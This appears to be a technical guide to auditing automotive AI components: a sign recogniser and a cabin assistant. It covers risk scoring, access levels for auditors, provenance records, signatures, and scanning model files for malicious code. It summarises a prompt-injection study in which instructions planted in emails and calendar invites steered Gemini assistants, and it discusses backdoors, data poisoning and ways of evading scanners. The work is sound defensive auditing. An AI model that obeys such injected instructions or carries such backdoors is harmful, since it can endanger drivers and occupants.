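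Competent people will also disagree about the scores. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) works through a TARA for camera perception with a scale of high, medium and low. It rates the poisoning of training data as highly feasible, because uploading pictures is easy, and an adversarial sticker on a vehicle as medium, because the attacker has to get close. With the follower's score, the table above puts the two kinds of attack in the opposite order. The paper also assumes cars that drive themselves at least part of the time, where no driver may be ready to correct an error, so an integrator can't reuse its impact ratings for a car with ordinary driver assistance.

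The last step is *treatment*, in which the integrator chooses whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk. With the sign recogniser, the integrator could avoid the collision scenario by disconnecting the speed limiter, or reduce the risk by comparing each reading with the limit stored in the map. It could share the financial risk through a contract that requires the supplier to pay for a recall. If it retains the risk, it should record its reasons and assumptions.

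*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) provides a published example of risk treatment for the assistant. It adapts the automotive TARA to Google's Gemini assistants on phones and in homes. The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios by planting instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and in one case opened the windows of a flat. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. Google then added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and filters that look for injected instructions. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's assurance that the measures work is based on its own testing, which a carmaker's auditor would want to repeat.

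### From risk value to depth of testing

A risk value ranks threats but does not determine what evidence is enough, and Breier and Hou add a rule for this. Depending on the threat, a company may simply argue that the component resists the attack, must document its resistance with a summary of a relevant evaluation, or must demonstrate it with test results from production-like hardware that the assessors can review. A description of the defences does not count as documentation or demonstration because it does not measure how strong they are.

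The required evidence grows with the impact of a successful attack and the number of vehicles it could affect. One attack on a model could affect many vehicles, since every car of the type carries the same weights and a pattern that fools one may fool them all. For the sign recogniser, where the impact is also major, the audit must demonstrate resistance to altered signs and backdoors by testing the converted model with the real camera and the software that tracks signs between frames. Leakage of its training pictures probably has negligible impact, because they show public roads, and needs only a written argument.

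The assistant's moderate impact would normally require documentation. But under the same rule, a published attack on a comparable component raises the requirement to demonstration, and the work of Nassi and colleagues may well qualify. If it does, the auditor would send hostile messages to the real assistant and log every vehicle function it calls.

Some auditors would scale the work by safety level instead. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, sets out 50 requirements and ties each to the four levels in the industry's functional safety standard. This suits the sign recogniser fairly well but the assistant badly, because the levels reflect how often a hazard arises, how well a driver can control it and how badly it can injure people, and not how easily a stranger can cause it. The three requirements that the paper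 prints as examples are also "highly recommended" at all four levels, so those three wouldn't help an auditor decide what to skip.

Before spending weeks on sticker tests, the auditor should check for an easier way to cause the same harm. Breier and Hou would say that an easier attack *dominates* a harder one if it achieves everything the harder one can and takes no more effort on any factor, in which case testing the harder one adds nothing. Anyone can bolt a stolen 30 km/h sign to a motorway post, but other drivers see that sign too, so some of them slow down and somebody reports it. The sticker tests are still worth doing because a sticker that misleads only the camera can stay up for months.

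An easier attack path matters more in setting the audit's scope when it is a fault in the car itself. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components, and seven went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. If a workshop tool can overwrite the recogniser's weights without authentication, the integrator should close that route before paying anyone to look for subtle flaws in the weights.

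### Laboratory results and threats on the road

A high score for stickers doesn't mean that anyone is attacking cars with them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a separate scale for how close a demonstrated attack has come to real traffic. At level I, researchers have attacked the same type of AI on an unrelated task, such as face detection. At level II, they have attacked it on a driving task, such as classifying pictures of traffic signs. Level III requires an experiment in a vehicle or a similar testbed, and level IV requires a reported problem in a vehicle on the road.

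A 2024 classification of published attacks placed most of them at level II, including graffiti on signs and lines painted on the road to mislead steering. One attack on traffic signs and one lane-detection backdoor had reached level III, the backdoor on a small test vehicle. The classification lists a Tesla's collision with a truck at level IV but describes the cause as probably benign, so even the top level can include a failure without an attacker.

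An auditor can use the scale to label findings. If the delivered recogniser misread 300 of 1,000 digitally altered pictures of signs, for example, that would be a level II finding, and the auditor could not conclude that 30% of altered signs would fool the car. To reach level III, the auditor would have to print the altered signs and put them in front of the real camera, with the converted model and the tracking software running. The high provisional risk value is a reason to run that experiment, but rejecting the component before seeing the result would be premature.

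A low level doesn't show that a system is safe either. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a vulnerability can first appear at level III or IV. The scale also measures an attack's distance from vehicles, not its maturity. The Gemini attacks worked on products in everyday use, yet on a literal reading they are at level I for cars because they didn't involve driving. If the cabin assistant runs on similar software, moving from level I to level III may take an afternoon.

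### When AI tools make an attack cheaper

Time and expertise account for most of the points in a first attacker's score, and AI tools reduce both. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term by cutting the time, expertise and effort that attacks need. Sabin's *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other signatories called for urgent action in an open letter in August 2026. In September the Japanese carmakers' association warned that the most advanced AI models can quickly find flaws in vehicle software. The association's members were still discussing countermeasures, according to AutoPro's *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026).

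All of this concerns software in general and doesn't measure how much faster an attacker with AI help can build a sticker pattern or poison a dataset, so an auditor can't use it to set a new score. The auditor can instead lower time and expertise by one level each and see what changes. For the first attacker with a sticker, six months becomes one month and an expert becomes a proficient person. The total drops from 28 to 12, feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk value goes from 1 to 4. The backdoor's total falls from 14 to 8, and its risk value also ends at 4. The text message was already easy, and its risk value stays at 3. A rating that changes this much under a plausible assumption shouldn't justify skipping a test.

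The jump is so large partly because the scale puts 13 points between one month and six. In *Automotive Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), a talk for the industry's information-sharing group, Auto-ISAC, Dan Massey of the US National Science Foundation made the case both that AI fundamentally changes automotive security and that the established principles still hold. Both seem right for TARA, since the five factors still make sense but scores from 2024 may be out of date.

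Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the design or the attackers considered change, when they discover another secret or security decision that needs protection, or when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. In the running examples, these triggers would include a new base model, a connection from the recogniser to automatic braking, or a new function for the assistant. AI tools improve without any such event, so the integrator should also schedule regular reviews. Once a year seems a reasonable minimum, and the auditor should redo the ratings sooner if a new tool makes one of the scored steps routine.

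### What each kind of access can reveal

The supplier's cooperation limits what an auditor can test. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, while *white-box access* lets the auditor inspect the model's internals. In a documents-only audit, the auditor never runs the model.

| Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Gaps in data records, an unnamed base model, test pictures that the supplier also used for training | False records, and any behaviour that nobody wrote down |
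| Black-box | Wrong outputs on the inputs tried, including errors that conversion caused | A backdoor whose trigger no tester happens to use |
| White-box | Inputs designed to cause the worst errors, suspicious patterns in the weights | A well-hidden backdoor, and conversion errors if the auditor has only the delivered file |

Auditors need documents to answer some questions, whatever their level of access to the model. Alagarswamy and colleagues separate checks that rest on evidence from checks that rest on measurement. Auditors can measure the worst error under attack, but they need evidence to determine whether the training and test images were independent, because the weights alone don't show this.

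Black-box testing has a statistical limit. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen road pictures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.1% (three divided by the number of tests). This figure holds only for pictures like those in the sample. Testing another 30,000 ordinary pictures would not reveal an error triggered by a yellow sticker that never appears in ordinary traffic.

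With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's weights to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the output, and then alter the picture in the most damaging direction. A black-box tester has to estimate that direction from many queries, although the recogniser's confidence score helps. *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2024) found white-box testing more popular for neural networks, for roughly this reason. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want white-box testing in audits, but warn that a white-box attack not tailored to the model can create false confidence.

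An attacker can buy a car and try to copy its model from the data that flows between the car's chips. The sign recogniser's base model is also public, so everyone has white-box access to a closely related model. Suppliers can object that a white-box audit exaggerates the danger because real attackers won't have the weights. That objection is fair for a model that exists only on a guarded server, but weaker for one in a car.

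### The supplier's secrets

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse to share a model's weights. For the small firm that makes the sign recogniser, the weights may be most of what it owns, and a rival with a copy could skip years of collecting pictures. The assistant's supplier may have no right to share a language model it licenses from a developer. A leak from the auditor would also give attackers white-box access, which makes attacks easier.

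Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose giving the model in confidence to a trustworthy, independent third party. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines everything, and sends the integrator its findings but not the weights. This needs no new technology and allows the deepest audit. However, the agreement doesn't prevent a leak. It only lets the supplier seek damages afterwards, and a small supplier might go out of business before collecting them.

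Supervised on-site access keeps the files on the supplier's computers. The auditor brings test programs, runs them while an employee watches, and leaves with agreed results. This takes staff time on both sides, and a search that needs weeks of computing may not fit into a visit. The supplier also controls the machine, so the auditor should compute the model's hash there and compare it with the hash of the delivered file.

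Secure hardware can replace some of the supervision. Certain processors run a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read, and produce a signed statement identifying the program. The supplier loads encrypted weights, the auditor loads the tests, and only the results leave the protected memory. Suitable servers can be rented, so the main expense is usually preparing the model and the tests. Both parties have to trust the chip maker. The protection isn't absolute, because power use and other physical traces can reveal a model's parameters, as Breier and Hou note. The vehicle's own chip may also lack this feature. The audit then covers the delivered model, and someone still has to test the converted one.

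A *zero-knowledge proof* requires less trust. The supplier commits to one set of weights by publishing a short value computed from them. For each test, it then proves mathematically that those weights produced the output, without revealing them. This stops a supplier from showing the auditor a clean model and shipping another, provided that the integrator can tie the committed value to the delivered file. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. At an illustrative one minute per picture, 10,000 test pictures would take about a week on one machine. The proof also shows only that the calculation was done correctly. A supplier could produce valid proofs that a backdoored recogniser read 10,000 ordinary signs correctly, so the method gives the auditor trustworthy black-box results and little more.

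The integrator should insist on white-box access to the sign recogniser, by one of the first three routes, because the recogniser has a major impact and an untraced base model. For the assistant, the main question is whether a message can trigger a vehicle function, and the auditor can answer it with black-box tests of the complete system. These tests require the assistant's standing instructions and function list, but probably not its weights.

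### Who audits, and who pays

Roberts and colleagues found that the rules leave the details of testing largely to suppliers, vendors and the technical services that test for approval authorities. Many of the methods in use, such as attempts to break in through network connections, come from office computing. A tester with ten years of that experience may never have looked for a backdoor in a model's weights, and a machine-learning researcher may not know that the car stores a sign after one reading. The audit team needs both kinds of knowledge. A certificate is weak evidence that someone can find a backdoor, so the integrator could instead give candidates a model with a planted one and see who finds it.

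If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the supplier may not hire it again after a harsh report. Having the integrator pay helps, but the integrator may not welcome a finding that delays its launch. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call for independence but do not settle who should pay for it.

A few contract terms reduce the pressure on the auditor to be lenient. The integrator picks the auditor, fixes the fee before work starts and pays it whatever the result. The auditor sends the full findings to the integrator and the supplier at the same time, so the supplier can correct factual errors but can't negotiate the wording before the integrator sees it. If the supplier ends the audit early, the auditor must record this in the report. For components with major or severe impact, a second team can repeat a sample of the tests. The first auditor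 has less to gain from being lenient if it knows this will happen.

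## Checking where the model came from and whether it is the one described

Before testing how a model behaves, the auditor has to establish which model the supplier has delivered. This requires a written record of the model's origins and a way to match that record to the delivered files. Without both, the auditor could spend weeks testing a model that never goes into a car.

### The G7 list of minimum elements

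An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and suppliers that make up an AI system. In May 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the G7 countries released a list of what one should contain. The French agency, ANSSI, presented it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the list's 50 elements into seven clusters.

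| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself: who wrote it, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, sensitivity, hash and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
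| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements and operating performance |

An origin check relies mostly on the models cluster. The *producer* field can hold several names, such as the firm that originally trained the model and the firm that fine-tuned it, so the sign recogniser's entry should name the university group as well as the supplier. The *version* field identifies the release, and it should read "unknown" if the producer gave no version. Two fields hold the model's hash and the algorithm that computed it. The hash may cover the weights, the whole model file or other related files, so the auditor has to ask which. The *training properties* field describes how the producer trained the model, including any fine-tuning, often by linking to a model card.

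*Lineage*, the chain of models from which this one descends, belongs in the model description field, together with capabilities and known limitations. A supplier could fill that field with two sentences about accuracy and leave out the parent model, and a program that only checks for empty fields would not detect the omission.

The G7 list adds to the general list for ordinary software, which the US cyber-security agency and its partners updated on 29 July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) introduces fields for each component's hash and licence and for the bill author's signature. It applies to AI software too, but the AI-specific fields are in the G7 document. It also allows files that aren't code to be omitted, so on a literal reading a supplier could leave out the weights. The integrator therefore needs the general list to cover the sign recogniser's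 runtime library and cropping code, and the G7 list to cover its weights and training pictures.

The G7 elements "are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that some fields, such as security controls, are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They suggest a shorter starting list that gives lineage its own field and lists a model's supplier separately from its creator. An integrator can write both changes into its purchase contract without waiting for the agencies.

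### What a hash proves

A program computes a hash by running every byte of a file through a fixed calculation. SHA-256, a common algorithm, produces a 64-character value whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same value.

The auditor computes the hash of the delivered file on a separate computer and compares it with the hash in the bill of materials. As with the version register under Regulation 156, a match rules out changes made after the hash was recorded, but not a backdoor that was already in the file.

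Comparing hashes also fails if an attacker can change both the model file and the hash it is checked against. Somebody who replaces the weights on the supplier's download server can usually also replace a bill of materials stored next to them. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish hashes, but the auditor should still get the hash through a different channel from the file, or ask for a signature.

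### What a signature adds

A supplier creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format designed for models, which often consist of many files. The signing program hashes each file, lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*, and signs the manifest. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model files don't change.

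The auditor checks who signed the manifest, verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of every delivered file and compares each hash with its entry in the manifest. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the signature counts as valid only if every file matches. The auditor should also look for extra files that the manifest doesn't mention.

Anyone can sign a file, so a valid signature from an unexpected signer is very little evidence of where a model came from. IBM tells users which email identity must have signed its models, though it still calls its model signing experimental. The contract for the traffic-sign recogniser should likewise name the supplier's signing identity.

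Anyone who steals a supplier's private key can sign anything in the supplier's name. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OMS format, reduces this risk by using short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the person checking a signature also confirms that it appears in a public log. A supplier that wants to keep its release dates private can run its own instance of Sigstore or use ordinary certificates.

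A signer can also attach claims about how it made the model or how the model performed.

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the one that somebody hashed | Who hashed it, and whether it is harmless |
| Valid signature on all files | A holder of the named identity's key signed these exact files | Whether the model was clean, and whether somebody stole the key |
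| Signed claim about origin | The signer stated which process and inputs produced the model | Whether the statement is true |
| Signed claim about a test score | The signer stated that the model reached this score | Whether the test was sound and relevant |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. The auditor can then compare the sign recogniser's hash from the end of training with the hash of the published version, and ask the supplier to explain any difference.

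NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the coalition. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verifying these signatures at download was still a manual step. An auditor should therefore ask for both the signature on the base model and the log of the supplier's check.

### Files that a signature misses

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other files that accompany a model. People often change these files after signing. Signing the complete release and verifying the signature when the model runs prevents that attack. For the cabin assistant, the signature has to cover the standing instructions and the list of vehicle functions, because an attacker who edits those files can attack the assistant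 without changing the weights.

A signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. The assistant's supplier might download a language model that a third party has compressed by storing its weights at lower precision. The AI developer's signature covers the original weights but not the compressed file. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), every such change requires new hashes and a new signature.

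The third party can sign its own file, but this doesn't prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original. To check that, the auditor has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded the conversion in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it from the record alone. This is partly because the file format has no field for the build environment.

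Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories with better records. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the main compressed files. After they added the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight target files came out identical on a common type of processor. The supplier can therefore make the conversion checkable with little effort by recording the tool version, the settings, the compiler and any calibration data, and keeping a copy of that data.

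### A filled-in record for the sign recogniser

Suppose the small supplier sends this record with its delivery. The entries are illustrative, and the hashes show only their first and last characters. A *commit* is a fixed snapshot of the files in a repository.

| Field | Supplier's entry | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The supplier; a university vision group | The group confirms that it published the base model |
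| Version | 2.3.0 | Agrees with the delivery note |
| Parent model | The group's public model, at a named commit | The supplier's saved copy matches the public file |
| Parent's own parent | Unknown | The group's model card mentions earlier weights but doesn't name them |
| Training data | 400,000 pictures, 150,000 of them from a labelling firm | Invoices and file counts agree |
| Training | Fine-tuning on road signs | Agrees with the training log |
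| Hash of configuration | 77b0…e92d | Match |
| Hash of weights | 9f3a…c17e | 41d8…06b2, a mismatch |

The auditor investigates the hash mismatch first, because test results mean little until the auditor knows which file is being tested. A damaged download would also cause a mismatch, so the auditor asks for the file again by another route. If the hash is still 41d8…06b2, the auditor asks for the hash of the copy in the supplier's release archive, the training log for that copy, and a list of people who can change the archive.

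The supplier might reply that it corrected some mislabelled pictures, retrained the model and shipped version 2.3.1 with the old bill of materials. That is plausible, but somebody hiding a swapped file could say the same. The auditor asks for a new bill of materials, a dated log of the retraining and a signature covering the whole delivery, and restarts the origin check. Results from any tests on version 2.3.0 don't apply to the new weights.

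If the supplier can't match the delivered weights to any release it made, the integrator should reject the delivery, even if the model does well in tests. This causes little delay if the supplier keeps orderly records, because it can send the right file within a day.

Identifying the unknown ancestor takes longer. The auditor asks the university group which weights it started from and reads its training code and any published paper. Fine-tuned weights often stay close to the originals, so comparing them with those of well-known public models may suggest a candidate. If the auditor identifies the ancestor, they then look for it in databases of models that researchers have flagged as unsafe.

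The search may fail because the person who trained the model has left and nobody kept notes. Rejecting every model with a gap this far back in its history would probably rule out much of what suppliers build on. But the speed limiter uses this recogniser's output, so the integrator shouldn't accept the model unconditionally. The integrator could require the supplier to retrain from a base model with a known history, or require a more demanding search for backdoors. Retraining is better if the supplier can afford it, because a search can miss a well-hidden backdoor.

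The gap becomes grounds for rejection if the supplier knows the ancestor but won't name it, even in confidence to the auditor, or if the supplier has met neither condition by the time the integrator has to decide.

### How complete and accurate real records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every bill had the basic identifying fields, but only 39% named a dataset and 17% listed technical limitations. Nearly all had text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) went beyond placeholder text.

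These scores reflect the tool as well as the models. None of the 97,940 bills listed an intended use, although many model cards describe one, so the tool probably missed it. Documentation also varies by task. About 84% of the study's 1,082 image classifiers had a named dataset, compared with 38% of its 82,591 text generators. These figures suggest the auditor has a better chance of tracing the sign recogniser's base model than the cabin assistant's.

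A complete bill of materials can still be wrong. *AIGen* (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to help write these bills from project files. The tool's developers rated 124 fields from eight projects and judged 59% perfect and 32% good. The remaining 9% had substantial gaps or factual errors, and the language model occasionally invented information. Eight projects are too few to predict the error rate for an automotive supplier. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports other faults in generated bills, including missing hashes, invalid timestamps and components listed as the wrong type.

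A program can find the mechanical faults in seconds. To find other faults, the auditor should pick several entries and trace each back to evidence, as with the invoices and file counts in the worked example. This matters most for the entries on parent models and training data, since an error there could hide a compromised source.

### When somebody takes over a name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can exploit this after an owner deletes an account. The attacker registers the abandoned account name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. Any program that fetches the model by name then downloads the attacker's version.

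Transferring a model to a new owner can expose it to the same attack. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the old name still appears to work. But if the original owner's account is deleted, somebody else can register its name and upload a model under the old model name, which stops the redirect, as SC Media explains. The researchers found models with abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues. They demonstrated the attack on both platforms and gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure, according to OODAloop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*.

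The university group in the running example could easily cause this by accident. A doctoral student publishes the vision model from a personal account, graduates and deletes the account. A year later the supplier rebuilds its recogniser with a script that downloads the base model by name. The new bill lists the same name and producer as before, and the supplier may honestly believe they are correct.

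A hash from the original download would expose the change. OODAloop repeats the usual advice to request a specific commit and keep models in trusted storage. The auditor can ask to see the stored base model and read the build script. A script that requests a model by name alone is a finding even if nobody has taken over that name, because the next rebuild could fetch a different model.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the programming tools for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, that let an attacker hijack model uploads by claiming a storage location. A supplier that signs its model before uploading it, and checks the signature before using the uploaded copy, would notice if an attacker had replaced the model.

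### Trade secrets

Suppliers who are reluctant to share their weights may also object that a full bill of materials would show competitors how they built their models. Friedman and Leiserson note that many large AI developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be missing for the most widely used models.

The supplier has no good reason to withhold the model's hash or version number from the integrator, since a hash doesn't reveal the weights and a version number reveals very little. It can show the base model's name and the data sources only to the independent auditor, who then confirms to the integrator that these entries exist and agree with the evidence. Training settings matter less to an origin check and can usually stay private.

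CISA's list supports this approach. Under it, a bill's author should state whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld, and give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. The distinction matters to an auditor because a supplier can show somebody a withheld entry in confidence, but not an unknown one. CISA also allows buyers to treat a bill as incomplete if its author withholds essential component data.

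The developer of the cabin assistant's AI model may refuse to show outsiders its training data. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers then ask for a formal statement or an outside assessment that the data meets a particular requirement. Such a statement is weaker than an entry in a bill of materials, because if researchers later discover that a public dataset contains poisoned text, the integrator can't search its own records for the dataset's name. The contract should oblige the supplier to find out whether the developer used a dataset or model that the integrator names, and to answer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days.

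## Checking model files and their software for malicious code and known flaws

An auditor who has matched a delivery to its records still shouldn't open the files on an ordinary computer. Some kinds of model file can run malicious code when loaded, even if their hash and signature are correct, and engineers often load them on computers that hold source code, passwords and signing keys.

### Why loading a model can run code

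Many developers save models with pickle, a module included with the Python programming language. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program. Python follows the file's instructions to rebuild the saved object, and these instructions can call nearly any Python function. They normally call functions that reassemble the weights, but a malicious file can also call a function that runs a system command.

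Developers have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is convenient and remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and about 21% offered no other model format.

Other formats carry less.

| Format | What the file carries | Can loading run code? | What the auditor still has to check |
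|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.pt, .pth, .bin, .pkl) | Instructions that rebuild almost any Python object | Yes, by design | Every function the file calls |
| safetensors | Weights, with their names and shapes | No known way | The separate code that defines the model |
| ONNX | Weights and a computation graph made of predefined operations | Unlikely with standard operations | Custom operations, which need an extra code library |
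| GGUF | Weights, settings and text templates, mostly for language models | No known way in the format itself | The templates, and bugs in the program that reads the file |
| Compiled engine | Weights and instructions compiled for a particular chip | Yes, the chip runs those instructions | Who built the engine, and from which file |

Compiled engines are the model format closest to deployment in the car, and they have had the least testing. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a detection tool that can open engines for NVIDIA's chips, but they left these engines out of their tests because public sites host few of them and researchers have documented few attacks involving them. An integrator can avoid most of the uncertainty by accepting an ONNX file, checking it and building its own engine from it.

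A model file may still be able to run malicious code when the format or setting used to load it is labeled "safe". *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models. Each flaw let a model file run code, even though both tools describe models in plain data. Keras also ignored its "safe mode" without warning for files in an older format. Keras later fixed this, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection.

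### How scanners look for malicious code

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it calls with a list of forbidden ones. ModelScan and PickleScan work this way, and Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded files. A scan usually takes a few seconds. However, no list can include every function that could do harm, and a scanner can't check content it can't unpack.

A loader can block every function that is not on a permitted list. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a "weights-only" loader that does this and has used it by default since version 2.6. Some libraries built on PyTorch turn it off because their models need other functions, so an auditor should read the supplier's loading code. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, generates a separate list for each library by analysing which functions its benign models need.

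A tracing tool runs the model in an isolated environment and records its requests to the operating system. Ali and Case's ModelShield looks for suspicious sequences of requests, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Tracing can miss code that runs only on a certain date, after a certain input, or on another operating system.

A scanner can inspect the computation graph in formats such as ONNX and list its operations. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph, and some of its operations can read files or use a network. In Ali and Case's tests, two scanners flagged such operations in malicious SavedModel files but gave the same warnings for harmless models that contained them. It helps to check what the operation would act on, such as the file it would open. An auditor can apply a stricter rule to the sign recogniser, since its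 graph doesn't need to open any files.

### How well the scanners work

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models, and Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same collection. For a loader with a permitted list, a false alarm means it refused to load a harmless model.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
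| PyTorch weights-only loader | Permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and patterns of known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Tracing | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Tracing | 44 | 0 |

The permitted lists caught all the malicious files, but they would be hard to use with a sign recogniser. Of the collection's 63 models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, the weights-only loader opened none and PickleBall opened 19.

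ModelShield's 37 misses are less alarming than they look. In 23 cases, the planted code ran but only did things the tool counts as harmless, such as printing a message. Nine other files needed software that was missing or a different operating system, four were defective, and one contained no malicious code. An auditor should be stricter than the tool, because even if a sign recogniser only prints a stranger's message when it loads, somebody has put code in the file.

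A quarter of that collection was malicious, a far higher share than on public sites. Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in spring 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Fickling had caught only two of the 84 malicious models in the earlier collection because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives, so a scanner's score depends heavily on how the attacker packaged the file. ModelShield's score on the 41 means little because ModelShield found them.

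A smaller test better shows what ModelShield misses. The four scanners that don't run the model flagged 565 of 10,000 models between them, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. The other 557 flagged models were false alarms, which would be a serious burden for a public site. An integrator that receives perhaps 20 model components a year can have someone examine every alarm, so it should choose tools that miss little, even if they raise more false alarms.

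Attackers can also test their files against free scanners before publishing them. Ali and Case tested four scanners against 29 published ways of evading them, which mostly involve less familiar functions or unusual packaging. The best scanner caught 19, and nine variants got past all four. ModelShield caught all 29, but every test file did something visible when it ran, which favours tracing.

A simple check of file size would have exposed one real attack. A file on Hugging Face was supposed to hold a language model of about 300 megabytes but was only 10 kilobytes. It gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days without the site's scanners flagging it.

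### The checks in order

If the sign recogniser arrives as a pickle file, the auditor first quarantines it on a computer with no passwords or signing keys and no connection to the company's network. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate revised its supply-chain guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, and that the main additions included recommendations on quarantine and on testing AI data before full adoption. New versions of the software the model needs should also stay in quarantine, for perhaps a week.

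Next the auditor identifies each file's format from its contents, because the file extension can be ambiguous. A file ending in .pth may be a PyTorch model, or it may be a Python configuration file that can run code whenever Python starts. The auditor unpacks every archive, lists every file and compares sizes with the documentation. The recogniser's 25 million weights should take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each, so a much smaller or larger file needs an explanation. The auditor may also find forgotten pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the pickle version after converting a model to safetensors, and that some fine-tuned language models come with an extra pickle file of training settings.

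The auditor then scans the delivery with at least two tools that work differently or can open different kinds of packaging. An error or a timeout must not count as a pass. ModelAudit missed three of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, and it had stopped responding in all three cases. The audit record should include each tool's version, because the lists that the tools check against change.

If the scans find nothing, the auditor converts the model to a format that can't carry code. The safest way is to open the pickle file with the weights-only loader and write the weights to a safetensors file. If the loader rejects the file, the supplier should export the model to ONNX or safetensors from its own training software. Opening the file without restrictions is risky even on an isolated computer, because malicious code could alter the weights during conversion.

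The auditor checks the new file with reference inputs, a fixed set of pictures for which the supplier has recorded the correct model's outputs. The supplier then confirms and signs the new file. Conversion removes code from the file but not any behaviour that somebody planted in the weights.

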